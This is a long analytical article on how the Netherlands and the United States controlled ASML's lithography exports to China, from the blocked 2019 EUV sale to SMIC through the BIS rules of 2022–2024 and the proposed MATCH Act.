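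Neither deal is likely to have given American officials a secret veto over the SMIC sale. If they had held a contractual right to stop the export, they would have had little reason to add up the value of the machine's American parts.

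## How was the sale of an EUV machine to SMIC stopped?

The sale stopped because ASML's Dutch export licence expired on 30 June 2019 and the Dutch government did not issue another. American officials had spent about a year urging the Dutch to block the sale. They had not found an American export rule that covered the machine, so Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) wrongly credits "U.S. rules imposed in 2019". The light source may still have played a part, because two journalists who covered ASML for Bloomberg write that American officials threatened to withhold parts from San Diego.

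### SMIC's order

SMIC ordered the machine in April 2018, according to Nikkei Asian Review's *ASML chip tool delivery to China delayed amid US ire* (2019). The news came out a month later. DutchNews' *Chip machinery maker ASML wins first order from China* (2018) gave the price as $120 million and listed larger EUV orders from TSMC (eight machines), Samsung (six) and Intel (three). It also called this ASML's first order from China, which can't be right, because ASML's *Clarification on SMIC volume purchasing agreement* (2021) describes a January 2018 deal to supply SMIC with DUV machines.

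Nikkei put the cost of one EUV machine, with service contracts, at about €150 million, more than SMIC's entire profit for 2018 ($134 million). SMIC ordered the machine shortly after the US government banned ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from using American technology. ASML said at the time that it would treat its Chinese customers like any others, and that it had permission from the Dutch and European authorities to sell them EUV machines.

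Alper and colleagues describe this permission as an export licence that the Dutch government granted in 2018. They don't give the exact date or the government's reasons, and Dutch officials do not discuss individual licences.

The first reports were that ASML was expected to deliver the machine by early 2019, according to CDRinfo's *Chinese Chipmaker SMIC Orders $120m EUV System* (2018). In November 2019, a person who knew ASML's thinking told Nikkei that the company had planned to deliver it at the end of that year and finish installation by mid-2020. Nikkei did not explain why the dates differed. ASML would have had a valid Dutch licence if it had shipped the machine on the earlier date.

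### A year of lobbying

The American campaign began in 2018. Alper and colleagues' sources say it followed the Dutch licence. A former senior US official told De Chant (2021), in *The Chip Choke Point*, that it started almost as soon as SMIC placed its order. American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves, and the Commerce Department carried out its audit in this context. Over the following months they also held at least four rounds of talks with the Dutch.

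The Defense Department did much of this work, and its officials met their Dutch counterparts several times to discuss the security risks. Some of the meetings were at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019. A few months after the lobbying began, De Chant reports, the Americans also asked Japan to promise not to sell next-generation lithography machines to Chinese companies. Stopping ASML would have made little sense if it left the market to a Japanese rival. The request to Japan had nothing to do with the American parts in ASML's machine.

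In the first half of 2019, President Trump's security advisers also called the Dutch ambassador in to the White House and asked that the machine stay out of China, according to *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* ("The most important machine in the world"), a Dutch book on the political struggle over ASML (Baazil and Koc, 2025).

On 3 June 2019 the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, was in The Hague for a business summit. Three people told Alper and colleagues that he urged the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to block the sale. In public, Pompeo asked only that allies not do "anything that would endanger our shared security interest", and did not mention chip equipment. ASML applied for a new licence that month, according to WorldECR's *US puts pressure on Netherlands to block 'sensitive technology' exports to China* (2020). The old licence expired unused on 30 June.

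### The White House meeting

Rutte visited the White House on 18 July 2019, eighteen days after the licence expired. Baazil and Koc say that nobody at the meeting was much concerned with the Strait of Hormuz, although the Dutch press had assumed that the Americans wanted to discuss it, having asked for a Dutch frigate there. Rutte sat in the Cabinet Room with his foreign minister, Stef Blok, and his foreign affairs adviser, David van Weel, across the table from Trump and his staff. They joked a good deal and talked about trade, jobs and investment until the Americans brought up SMIC's order.

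The Americans told Rutte that the machine must not go to China under any circumstances. He thanked them, said he understood their position and promised a carefully considered decision. As he left, they gave him a folder of classified analysis.

Baazil and Koc say the folder contained the work of American analysts, who wrote that Chinese chips were several generations behind and that an EUV machine would let China catch up in one leap. The analysts presented this as a military problem because the same chips can go into phones and weapons. Their argument was meant for a government that was free to decide either way and, as Baazil and Koc describe it, did not include a claim that American law covered the machine.

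In January 2020, Alper and colleagues had reported that Charles Kupperman, the deputy national security adviser, raised the sale at the same meeting. They could not establish whether Trump mentioned it to Rutte, whereas Baazil and Koc write that the message came directly from the president. Both accounts mention the classified document.

Dutch rules normally allow eight weeks for a licence decision. Counted from 30 June, that period ended on about 25 August. The foreign ministry's public database showed no new licence for the machine. Alper and colleagues conclude that the government "decided not to renew" shortly after the White House visit. The database doesn't quite establish that conclusion, because a missing licence can mean either a refusal or an unfinished review.

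### Checking the dates

Some accounts put these events a year too early. *US officials 'pressed' Dutch government over ASML sales to China* dates the White House meeting to July 2018. Silicon UK's *US 'Pressured' Netherlands To Block China Chip Equipment Sale* also dates the licence's expiry to 2018, and says it expired "shortly afterward, on 30 June", after a visit on 18 July. ioplus' *ASML is the premium Europe owes the U.S* (2023) describes a Dutch export ban "since 2018".

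The confusion is understandable because Rutte visited Trump in July of both years, and the Reuters report gave the day of the meeting without the year. But the report did give the year the licence expired, and NL Times' *U.S. pressured Dutch PM, gov't to stop sale of ASML chip machine* (2020) correctly identified the meeting as Rutte's second with Trump. The order of events matters because the meeting can explain why the government didn't issue a new licence, but not why the old one expired.

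The table separates the public record from what anonymous people told journalists. Alper and colleagues reported the anonymous information, unless the table names another source.

| Date | Public record | Anonymous sources |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | SMIC has since acknowledged that it was waiting for an EUV machine | Date of the order (Nikkei) |
| 2018 | A Dutch licence existed | The US campaign began after the Dutch granted it (two people) |
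| Late 2018 and January 2019 | Nothing | Meetings at the Dutch embassy (two people) |
| 3 June 2019 | Pompeo was in The Hague and spoke of shared security | He urged Rutte to block the sale (three people) |
| 30 June 2019 | The licence expired unused | |
| 18 July 2019 | Rutte was at the White House | He received an intelligence report (one former US official; also Baazil and Koc) |
| By late August 2019 | No new licence in the Dutch database | |

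The public record is strongest on what the Dutch government did and weakest on why.

### How the dispute became public

Nikkei first reported the delay on 6 November 2019. Three people told it that the shipment was "pending later notice". One person said that ASML had chosen to hold the machine back because it didn't want to anger the US government, but that it also didn't want to offend its customers in China, its fastest-growing market. Nikkei could not tell whether the delay came from American pressure or from ASML's wait for a new Dutch licence.

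ASML denied that it was giving in to Washington. The South China Morning Post's *Dutch chip maker ASML denies reports* quotes a spokeswoman as saying that "ASML just follows the law", and that the law required a licence that ASML did not have. SMIC told a Shanghai newspaper that the delivery was still at the "paperwork" stage. ASML's answer was accurate, since it could not legally have shipped the machine after 30 June, but it does not explain why the Dutch government was taking so long over the licence.

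After Reuters published an explanation on 6 January 2020, the Chinese and American ambassadors argued publicly about the dispute. China's ambassador in The Hague, Xu Hong, told the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that the Netherlands was politicising trade under American pressure. He warned that relations between the two countries would suffer if this continued, according to eeNews Analog's *China warns Netherlands over blocked ASML export*. The American ambassador, Pete Hoekstra, replied in the same newspaper that the technology "does not belong in certain places". DutchNews (2020), summarising the newspaper's reporting, wrote of "heavy political pressure" from the United States behind the scenes.

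A Dutch foreign ministry spokeswoman told Reuters that the government had "sovereign discretion" over licences for dual-use technology. The trade minister, Sigrid Kaag, said the government was studying the risks, the security criteria and the national interest, and would decide "in due course".

Bas Knoop, a reporter at Het Financieele Dagblad, found that nearly all parties in the Dutch parliament agreed that the Netherlands decides who gets an export licence. One member of the governing VVD party said the minister did not need ambassadors for that. A member of D66, another governing party, was less confident and compared the country to a ping-pong ball between China and the United States.

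### Why Washington relied on persuasion

Alper and colleagues write that American officials turned to persuasion because they could not block the sale themselves. The campaign's escalation supports this, as the talks with the Dutch moved up from defence officials to the secretary of state and finally the White House.

The Dutch trade press article *ASML forced to put Chinese EUV order on hold after US pressure* (van Gerven) likewise said that the United States had no formal means of forcing ASML to stop, but could appeal to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Such an appeal is also persuasion, because each member makes its own licensing decisions.

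ASML's statements fit this too. In early 2021 it told De Chant that it could not ship EUV machines to China until the Dutch government had processed its request, and that "the decision is with the Dutch authorities". It didn't mention an American licence.

One reason for caution is that the Dutch government never publicly ruled out that American law applied to the EUV machine. In February 2020 two members of parliament asked Kaag which products needed an American licence because of their American parts. Kaag (2020), in *Vragen van de leden Weverling en Wiersma*, answered in April that the American law was too broad and complex for her to say. She added that Dutch companies had probably needed American licences in the past, on top of Dutch ones. But the question was about products in general, and nothing in her reply suggests that American law had stopped this sale.

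### Did the Americans threaten to cut off the light source?

Even without a legal veto, American officials could use the American parts as a threat. Baazil and Koc write that they did so explicitly on 18 July, telling Rutte that if the Netherlands made the "wrong choice", the laser that only Cymer makes, in San Diego, would no longer reach the Netherlands and production of EUV machines would stop.

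This exchange is the most direct evidence that the light source affected the outcome, but Baazil and Koc don't say who told them about it. They spoke to more than a hundred people, nearly all of whom insisted on anonymity. They say that their important revelations always come from several people, and never from only one side.

The account also contains a technical mistake, because the laser in an EUV machine comes from Trumpf in Germany. Either the American officials or somebody retelling the meeting may have got this wrong. The threat would have worked just as well with the tin equipment from San Diego, but the mistake suggests that the passage is a paraphrase from memory.

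In its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025), ASML says that "a new Dutch book", evidently Baazil and Koc's, contains "highly inaccurate" statements. The company specifically disputes the claims that it offered to act on behalf of a government and that it knowingly broke agreements. Neither claim concerns the White House meeting, which ASML did not attend, according to Baazil and Koc's account.

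Alper and colleagues described the same meeting less than six months after it took place and did not mention a threat. Their source for the intelligence report was a former US official, who might have preferred to describe the Americans as persuading an ally, but Dutch participants might equally have preferred to remember a threat because it would help excuse giving way. A threat at the meeting is plausible, but the claim relies on one book and its unnamed sources.

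If the threat was made in July, it came too late to affect the licence that had expired in June. Baazil and Koc say that lower-ranking Americans had made the same urgent request to the Dutch several times that year, but do not say whether those officials had also threatened to withhold parts.

The Dutch would have had reason to worry even if nobody had mentioned the light source made in San Diego. Knoop pointed out in January 2020 that the United States could harm ASML economically if the Dutch government granted the licence. American customers such as Intel and Micron bought about 16% of the systems ASML sold in 2018. One person told Nikkei that the factory in Connecticut made a fifth of the components ASML needed for its machines. That figure is based on the number of components, not their value, so it doesn't contradict the audit. If it is roughly right, the Connecticut factory gave Washington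 at least as much leverage over ASML as the light source did.

Some of the American influence had nothing to do with ASML. Joris Teer, an analyst at the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, argued in the debate that ioplus covered that Europe cannot defend itself without American help. He described the restrictions on ASML as something Europe gives in return for this protection. Dependence on American protection can explain why a Dutch government would listen to Washington on almost any subject, but not why it gave way on the sale to SMIC in particular.

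### Did the Dutch reach their own judgement?

The Dutch government had good security reasons to refuse the licence, and may have come to believe in them. EUV machines were already on the Wassenaar list because of their possible military uses. Kaag told parliament in April 2020 that Dutch export policy was strict, and that officials assessed exports case by case and constantly reviewed the policy to protect national security. The folder Rutte took home contained an argument about the same security risks. If Dutch officials read it and agreed, American lobbying and Dutch judgement would both have contributed to the result.

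The same Dutch government had approved the sale in 2018, and neither the machine's capabilities nor the customer had changed by the summer of 2019. Van der Lugt (2024), in *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, notes that in the year the Dutch approved the licence, Rutte also gave Huawei an award for its contribution to the Dutch economy. She believes that the United States coerced the Netherlands. She also points out that American companies could still sell China their most advanced etching tools in 2019, so ASML bore most of the burden of a policy that Washington wanted.

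James Lewis of CSIS told De Chant that the Dutch, "left to their own devices", would have approved the licence. Lewis was an outside expert, but the approval in 2018 strongly supports his view. Dutch attitudes to China were changing slightly at the time. Knoop describes the government's China strategy of spring 2019 as a rather watery compromise between security and economic interests, after ministries, intelligence services and employers had worked on the text.

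Refusing the sale also did ASML little harm, so the Dutch government could have done it to satisfy Washington even if it had only mild doubts of its own. This makes its motive harder to judge. De Chant reported in early 2021 that ASML had orders for at least 42 EUV machines it had yet to deliver, so it could sell SMIC's machine to another customer. ASML also kept its Chinese business in older equipment. SMIC ordered $1.2 billion worth of DUV machines in the year to March 2021, and China's share of ASML's revenue rose from 12% in 2019 to 18% in 2020.

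American pressure therefore probably changed the outcome. The available evidence can't show how much of its effect came from the intelligence, the alliance or the threat to ASML's supplies.

The Dutch handling of the application suggests that they wanted to avoid choosing openly between the United States and China. In *ASML "highly unlikely" to obtain EUV export license to China*, van Gerven reports that about a year after the old licence expired, an unnamed source told Bloomberg that a new one was "highly unlikely". The review was still open and had no end date. In February 2021, ASML still described its request as pending, some 20 months after it had applied for a decision that normally takes eight weeks. Leaving the application pending kept the machine out of China as effectively as a refusal, and Dutch ministers did not have to give Beijing a reason.

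Dutch ministers still insist that these decisions are theirs. In June 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the government agreed that unproven allegations or foreign pressure should not steer Dutch export controls. In July, Sjoerdsma (2026) replied with the single word "yes" in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen*.

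## How did US rules change after 2019?

An EUV machine no longer needs a large share of American parts to fall under US export law. Under a December 2024 rule, it only has to contain one computer chip made with American tools, and the US government presumes that chipmakers use such tools for every chip. The machine would therefore fall under US law even if ASML built the whole light source in Germany. But the rule exempts exports from the Netherlands, so ASML needs a Dutch licence, but not an American one, to ship an EUV machine from Veldhoven to Shanghai.

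American officials took four years to gain a say over exports of ASML's machine, and they began by restricting a buyer, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. In December 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put SMIC on its Entity List, a blacklist of companies that need a licence to receive goods covered by US export law. BIS said it would normally refuse licences for items that only the most advanced chips require, including EUV technology. The listing didn't give Washington a say over ASML's machine, because it applied only to goods already under US law.

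### Licences for people instead of machines

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced restrictions on US persons that applied whether or not equipment contained American parts. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) requires "US persons" to have a licence to support the development or production of advanced chips in China. The term covers US citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under American law and anyone in the United States. For logic chips, "advanced" meant roughly the 16 nm and 14 nm generations and anything newer.

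The restriction took effect on 12 October and covered services as well as foreign-made equipment that was otherwise outside US export law. American engineers, unlike Dutch ones, needed a licence to install a Dutch machine in an advanced Chinese factory.

The Bureau of Industry and Security based this licence requirement on its powers over weapons of mass destruction. Congress had told it to control US persons' work on nuclear explosives, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons, but those controls generally applied only to people who knew they were contributing to such a weapon. The Bureau argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made it harder for people to know this. Advanced chips help model nuclear explosions and simulate missiles, so the Bureau required a licence even when a US person could not tell what the chips were for.

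ASML told its American staff that same week to stop serving customers in China until further notice. The restriction would have affected EUV machines only if the Dutch government had approved a sale. ASML could then have shipped the machine without an American licence for the machine itself, but its American employees could not have helped to ship, install or maintain it. That would have been difficult for ASML because much of the expertise in the light source is in San Diego.

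The rest of the October 2022 package barely affected lithography. Its new equipment entry, 3B090, covered machines that deposit thin layers of metal on a wafer. Its two new foreign direct product rules covered advanced chips and supercomputers.

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security exempted individual Americans who work for companies based in the United States or in certain friendly countries, including the Netherlands. The bureau said the restriction discouraged these companies from employing Americans, even for work that allied governments already controlled or might soon control. The exemption did not cover companies, so ASML's American subsidiaries, which are themselves US persons, remained bound by the restriction.

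### The understanding with the Netherlands and Japan

Rules that bound only Americans gave Chinese factories a reason to buy Dutch and Japanese equipment instead. Many of the companies and trade groups that commented on the October 2022 rules made this point to the Bureau of Industry and Security. They also warned, as SEMI had in 2020, that foreign manufacturers would "design out" American parts. The Bureau replied that it was still seeking international agreement, but that the threat to national security was too urgent to wait.

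On 27 January 2023, officials from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding in Washington on controlling exports of chipmaking equipment. They did not publish a text, so outsiders know its terms mainly from the rules that followed. Japan added DUV immersion machines and other equipment to its control list on 23 July. The Dutch rule, published on 30 June, took effect on 1 September.

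The Dutch rule required a licence for ASML's NXT:2000i and later DUV immersion machines, and for some equipment that deposits material on wafers. It did not change the rules for EUV machines. It applied to exports to any country outside the European Union and did not mention China.

The Dutch used a measurement called overlay to separate newer DUV machines from older ones. Overlay describes how accurately a machine can place a new pattern on top of one it has already printed. A lower number means greater accuracy, which matters most in multi-patterning. The Dutch rule covered machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less, which left out two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.

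On 1 January 2024, ASML announced that the Dutch government had partly revoked an existing licence to ship the newer NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i machines, which affected a few customers in China. Bloomberg reported that American officials had asked ASML to halt some shipments of restricted machines before the Dutch rules took full effect. As with SMIC's EUV machine, the Americans wanted to stop a sale, and Dutch licensing was the legal means of doing so.

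### October 2023: any American part is enough for some DUV machines

Washington wanted the overlay limit set above 1.50 nm so that it would cover the 1970i and 1980i. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security added DUV immersion machines to its control list in two groups, those with an overlay of up to 1.50 nm and those with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.4 nm.

For the older, less accurate group, the Bureau cut the de minimis threshold from 25% to zero. Any amount of American content now brought one of these machines under US law, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The change applied only to machines that the buyer would use to develop or make advanced chips, and it did not apply if the exporting country had put the machine on its own control list. When the rule came out, only Japan had done so.

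From 17 November 2023, ASML needed an American licence, but not a Dutch one, to send a 1970i or 1980i to an advanced Chinese factory. This was the first time Washington had openly required a licence for a type of complete scanner that ASML built in the Netherlands.

In this case an American light source, such as the DUV lasers that Cymer makes, would have been enough to give the US government jurisdiction, but so would any other controlled American part.

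The Bureau of Industry and Security did not set a zero threshold for the newer DUV machines or EUV machines. For about a year, US law could cover an older DUV machine because of one American component, but could cover a far more advanced EUV machine only if its American content passed 25%. The Bureau was probably filling a gap, since the Dutch government already required licences for EUV machines and the newer DUV models. The Bureau wrote that it "does not need to impose additional controls" where another country has an equivalent one.

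### The Dutch take over licensing of the 1970i and 1980i

On 6 September 2024 the Dutch government announced that, from the next day, it would require a licence to export the 1970i and 1980i machines. ASML said it would now apply to the Dutch government for these licences instead of the American government.

Under the American rule, ASML no longer needed an American licence to export the two models once the Netherlands put them on its own control list, so the Bureau didn't have to change the rule. American officials had got the wider limit they wanted, and Dutch officials could again decide whether to license the exports.

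The Dutch government was still subject to American influence. It had left the restriction out of its own rule a year earlier, then adopted it after Washington imposed it unilaterally. It could now decide each application itself, but it knew that the Bureau could rewrite the American rule if it disliked the results.

### December 2024: one chip is enough

The Bureau of Industry and Security extended its legal reach to EUV machines on 2 December 2024. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) contains a new foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment. Under this rule, US law covers a foreign-made machine if it meets three conditions.

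The rule covers the most advanced kinds of chipmaking equipment, including the lithography machines in entry 3B001.f.1. One part of that entry covers EUV machines, which it describes as scanners with a light source wavelength "shorter than 193 nm". The other covers DUV immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less. The US formula for feature size uses a factor of 0.25 instead of the international list's 0.35, which brings these DUV machines under the 45 nm limit.

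The **destination** condition requires that the exporter know, or have reason to know, that the machine is going to Macau or to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

**A link to American technology.** Any one of three links will do:

- the machine is the direct product of certain American technology or software
- a factory outside the United States made the machine, using important equipment that is itself a direct product of American technology
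- the machine contains something that such a factory made

The last of these links is new, and it is why the rule is so broad. Earlier foreign direct product rules depended on how the finished product was made, but this one also depends on how its components were made. Baker McKenzie calls it a "see-through" rule and expects companies to find it very hard to apply to equipment that contains other firms' components.

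The link can run through several companies and countries:

1. An equipment maker uses controlled American technology to develop a tool for etching wafers.
2. A chip factory in Taiwan uses the tool to make a simple controller chip.
3. A Dutch supplier puts the chip on a circuit board.
4. ASML builds the board into an EUV machine.

An EUV machine bound for China now falls under US law, even though its controller chip came from outside the United States and the etching tool used to make the chip may have too. The chip does not have to be advanced, expensive or near the light source.

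A note in the rule confirms that a single chip can be enough. "Production" of a chip includes packaging and testing as well as printing the circuits, so a chip would count even if the only relevant tool was the one that tested it. The Bureau of Industry and Security studied supply-chain data and concluded that American tools, or foreign tools based on American technology, are very common in chip factories. It therefore presumes that every chip was produced with at least one of them.

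In its guidance for exporters, the Bureau calls this presumption a "red flag", a warning sign that a company must resolve before shipping. If a listed machine contains a chip, the exporter should suspect that US law applies. ASML could in theory prove that none of the chips in a machine had any contact with such a tool, but it would have to trace every chip on every board from hundreds of suppliers.

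The direct product rule covers chips made outside the United States. For US-origin chips, the Bureau added a parallel clause to the de minimis rule. The clause sets a zero threshold for the same types of machine, bound for the same countries, if they contain a US-origin chip listed in the electronics, computer or telecommunications sections of the US control list. Under the two clauses together, a chip's origin makes little difference.

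A companion rule covers a wider range of equipment, but only in transactions involving 16 blacklisted entities. It leaves out EUV machines, which the main rule already covers for all of China.

### What this means for the light source

ASML cannot avoid the 2024 rule by replacing some American modules with foreign ones, though that could have kept its machines under a lower de minimis threshold. If ASML moved all its San Diego work to Germany and its Connecticut work to the Netherlands, the American share of the machine might fall almost to zero, but the machine would still contain chips. To take it outside US law, ASML would need chips made, packaged and tested without any of the tools that the rule covers, and the Bureau doubts that such chips exist.

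The United States probably could not claim authority over ASML's EUV machines in 2019, but it has been able to since December 2024. That authority comes from American technology in the chip industry as a whole, so the United States could make the same claim about an EUV machine from a company with no American factory. The popular argument about Cymer is therefore still wrong about the reason, even though its conclusion is now correct.

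### Why ASML did not need an American licence

A product can be subject to US export law without needing a US licence. The December 2024 rule defines which machines it covers and, in separate sections, lists exemptions from the licence requirement.

The main exemption is for exporters in 33 countries, who do not need an American licence for a machine covered only by the new rule or its parallel clause. It does not apply if the exporter or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau, China or another country in the embargoed group. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists the 33 countries in Supplement No. 4 to Part 742 of its regulations. The list includes the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, but not South Korea or Taiwan.

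The Bureau's reason was that the listed governments belong to international export control groups and "have the authority to control key SME [semiconductor manufacturing equipment] items of concern". The Dutch government could therefore block exports of ASML's machines itself.

Another exemption covers exporters in any country that has "equivalent" controls. To qualify, the country must put the equipment on its own control list and review licence applications under the same policy as the United States.

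The difference between the two exemptions would matter if the Dutch minister approved the export of an EUV machine to Shanghai. The exemption for the 33 countries does not depend on what a government decides in a particular case, so under the December 2024 text ASML could ship the machine without US permission. The Bureau would have to change the rule to prevent that.

The Dutch government currently decides whether ASML can export an EUV machine to China, but Washington could take back that decision simply by removing the Netherlands from its list of exempt countries. The Netherlands would then be exempt only if its controls were equivalent to American ones, which would be hard to argue if it licensed an EUV machine for an advanced Chinese factory. Without an exemption, ASML would need a licence from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which generally refuses them for such factories.

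The value of the American light source could now affect who licenses a sale only if it pushed the machine's controlled American content above 25%. The exemptions are written for machines covered by the new rule or the parallel clause, and do not mention machines above that threshold. On the most natural reading, ASML would need an American licence for such a machine even though it ships from the Netherlands. The wording leaves some doubt, because the machine would also contain chips and so come under the new rule. The question probably has little practical importance, since the audit reportedly put the earlier machine below 25%.

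### One shipment under each set of rules

Suppose ASML wants to send one EUV machine from Veldhoven to a Chinese-owned factory in Shanghai that makes advanced logic chips. The machine costs $150 million and contains controlled American modules worth the same invented figure of $20 million, or 13.3% of its price. It also contains ordinary computer chips.

| Rules | Is the machine under US law? | Does ASML need an American licence for it? | Does ASML need a Dutch licence? |
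|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No, 13.3% is below the 25% threshold | No | Yes |
| October 2022 | No, for the same reason | No, but American staff need one to help with it | Yes |
| October 2023 | No, the zero threshold covers only some DUV machines | No, and ASML's American staff are exempt | Yes |
| December 2024 | Yes, because of the chips | No, the Netherlands is on the list of exempted countries | Yes |
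| December 2024, with the Netherlands taken off the list (hypothetical) | Yes | Yes, unless Dutch controls still count as equivalent | Yes |

Under all four actual sets of rules, the Dutch government decides whether the machine can be exported. In 2019, the US government could have overruled a Dutch approval only if the machine had contained more American content or with a new legal theory. Since December 2024, it has needed only to amend a list to do so.

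The Bureau could make the amendment quickly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows it to change its rules without first asking for public comments. The December 2024 rule took effect three days before it was published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, although companies had until 31 December to comply with the equipment controls. An EUV sale takes much longer than a rule change, as SMIC's order showed, so American officials would have months to react.

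The obstacles to taking the Netherlands off the list are political, as they were for the plan to lower the threshold for Huawei. The administration could do it without a vote in Congress, but would have to accept an open dispute with an ally whose cooperation it wants on other controls.

### Machines outside the Netherlands

The country exemption matters much less for machines that have already left Veldhoven. TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea were the largest buyers on the EUV order list that DutchNews published in 2018. If either company sold a used machine to a factory in Shanghai, it would be exporting from a country that is not on the American list, so it would need an American licence unless its own government's controls counted as equivalent.

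The December 2024 rule adds most to American power over EUV machines when they are resold from places such as Taiwan. The Dutch government licenses exports from the Netherlands, which do not include these resales. Before the rule, US law would have covered such a resale only if the machine had enough American content or met one of the narrower tests.

Howard Lutnick suspects that an EUV machine may be operating in China. ASML says it never shipped one there, so a machine in China would probably have come from somewhere else. Anyone who moved one there from Taiwan or South Korea after the end of 2024 without a US licence may well have broken US law, even if the light source was not the reason the law applied.

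### Does the exemption still apply?

Events in 2026 suggest the Netherlands still has its exemption. The MATCH Act gives allies a deadline to adopt matching restrictions, which would make little sense if the Commerce Department already required American licences for exports from allied countries. Fedasiuk and Torres also treat extending US rules to allied lithography machines as a step Washington has yet to take.

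## Could Washington withhold the light source and its spare parts?

US officials could block exports of the San Diego modules, or allow them only if ASML agreed not to build the modules into machines for China. The threat is strongest against EUV machines, but nobody has confirmed that China has any. The most advanced scanners known to be in Chinese factories are DUV immersion machines, and a Japanese company also makes light sources for those.

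### Two ways to cut off the parts

A droplet generator shipped from San Diego is itself an American export, so Washington can control it regardless of the American share of the finished machine. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could require a licence for every shipment to ASML in Veldhoven and refuse every application. Once ASML's stock of modules ran out, it could not finish EUV machines for any customer.

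The Bureau could instead restrict what ASML does with the parts. Suppose the Dutch government licensed an EUV machine for Shanghai:

1. The Bureau lets San Diego ship droplet generators to Veldhoven on condition that none goes into a machine for China.
2. ASML puts one into storage. It is still an American product, so the condition still applies.
3. If ASML builds it into the Shanghai machine, ASML breaks US law, even if American parts make up only 13% of the machine's value.

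ASML could get around the condition only by getting droplet generators elsewhere, and it has no other known supplier. This is the closest US law comes to the veto in the popular claim, and here the American origin of the parts does matter.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would let officials control an ally's machines by "restricting the end-uses of essential components". The bill limits this method to components "already subject to U.S. jurisdiction", a description that fits the San Diego modules. For now, such a restriction would have little effect on EUV machines, because the Dutch government already refuses to license their export to China.

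Such a restriction would depend on ASML's cooperation, because only ASML's records would show where each module ended up. A droplet generator meant for TSMC's machine could go into SMIC's instead, and an American official in San Diego would see only a shipment to the Netherlands. ASML would probably comply, because it has factories in California and Connecticut and sells to American chipmakers. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, lists fines, seizure of assets and the loss of American technology as penalties a company could face for defying American controls.

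### What a broad cut-off would cost

Stopping all shipments would be easier to enforce but far more damaging, because TSMC, Samsung, Intel and Micron also depend on ASML's machines. In 2018, a cut-off at San Diego would have held up the one EUV machine SMIC was waiting for and the 17 that TSMC, Samsung and Intel had on order between them.

Withholding the light source and its spare parts would do more harm now than before. ASML had record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which Quell attributes to demand from AI. Much of that demand comes from the chipmakers that supply American AI companies, especially TSMC, which makes Nvidia's processors. Pressuring the Dutch this way would therefore delay America's own supply of AI chips.

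A cutoff would probably disrupt machines already in use as well, because the modules that appear to keep the droplet generators supplied with tin are made in San Diego. The Bureau could allow spare parts to go straight to factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. It could not protect new machines this way, because ASML ships them from the Netherlands.

According to Baazil and Koc, American officials made a threat of this broad kind in July 2019. Carrying it out would have been terrible policy, but the threat could still have worked. ASML would have lost its most important product almost at once, while its customers could have kept using their existing machines. Repeating the threat would be risky because it would give ASML a reason to move the work out of the United States.

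ChinaTalk cites a similar attempt in 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the order a few months later.

The comparison has limits. ChinaTalk notes that European leaders regarded the pipeline as vital to their energy supply, whereas sales to China matter mainly to particular companies. The Dutch government would also have fewer ways to resist, because even if it told ASML to ignore an American order, it could not make a factory in California ship parts.

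### The DUV machines already in China

The gas laser in a DUV immersion machine wears out. According to ChinaTalk, an ASML engineer replaces the laser, but the new one usually comes from an authorised supplier, such as Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton. Cymer already needs an American licence to supply SMIC from San Diego, because SMIC is on the US blacklist.

If Washington refused all such licences, SMIC could turn to Japan's Gigaphoton. ChinaTalk treats Gigaphoton and Cymer as alternatives, although it does not explain how easily a factory could fit one maker's laser into a machine built around the other's. It also names a possible Chinese replacement, Beijing RSLaser, and describes a busy trade in unauthorised spare parts, some of them based on leaked designs. Control of Cymer therefore gives Washington much less leverage without Japan's help.

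Withholding service might do more harm than withholding lasers. ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip equipment, keep full-time staff at Chinese factories to calibrate machines, replace parts and prevent breakdowns. The Dutch and Japanese governments allow this even for machines the companies can no longer sell to the same customer. The American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are not allowed to service advanced Chinese factories.

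ChinaTalk reports that some unnamed experts think the machines would stop working within a year without ASML and Tokyo Electron, but it gives good reasons to doubt this. Most of the service engineers are Chinese and were hired locally, and some work for subcontractors. If ASML left, Chinese chipmakers could offer them more money to keep servicing the machines.

Parts would be harder to replace than people, though ChinaTalk acknowledges that nobody knows what would happen if China lost access to them. It suggests that China could use its own equipment to etch wafers and deposit material, but more slowly and in lower volumes. It identifies no such alternative for lithography. If ASML's machines stopped, advanced chipmaking in China might not recover for years.

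An EUV machine in China, if there is one, would already be in this position. If ASML's denial is accurate, whoever ran it would have to find tin equipment and mirrors elsewhere.

### What the MATCH Act would require

The MATCH Act would target machines, parts and service together, and would put pressure on Japan as well as the Netherlands. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026 with ten co-sponsors from both parties. Pete Ricketts, also a Republican, introduced a version in the Senate eleven days later with Andy Kim, Jim Risch and Chuck Schumer.

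Both versions would ask allied countries that make chip equipment for two sets of controls.

Allies would refuse licences to sell or service the listed equipment anywhere in China. The list includes every DUV immersion machine, however old or inaccurate, and all equipment that already needs an American licence for China, including EUV machines. Factories that foreign companies already own and run in China would be exempt.

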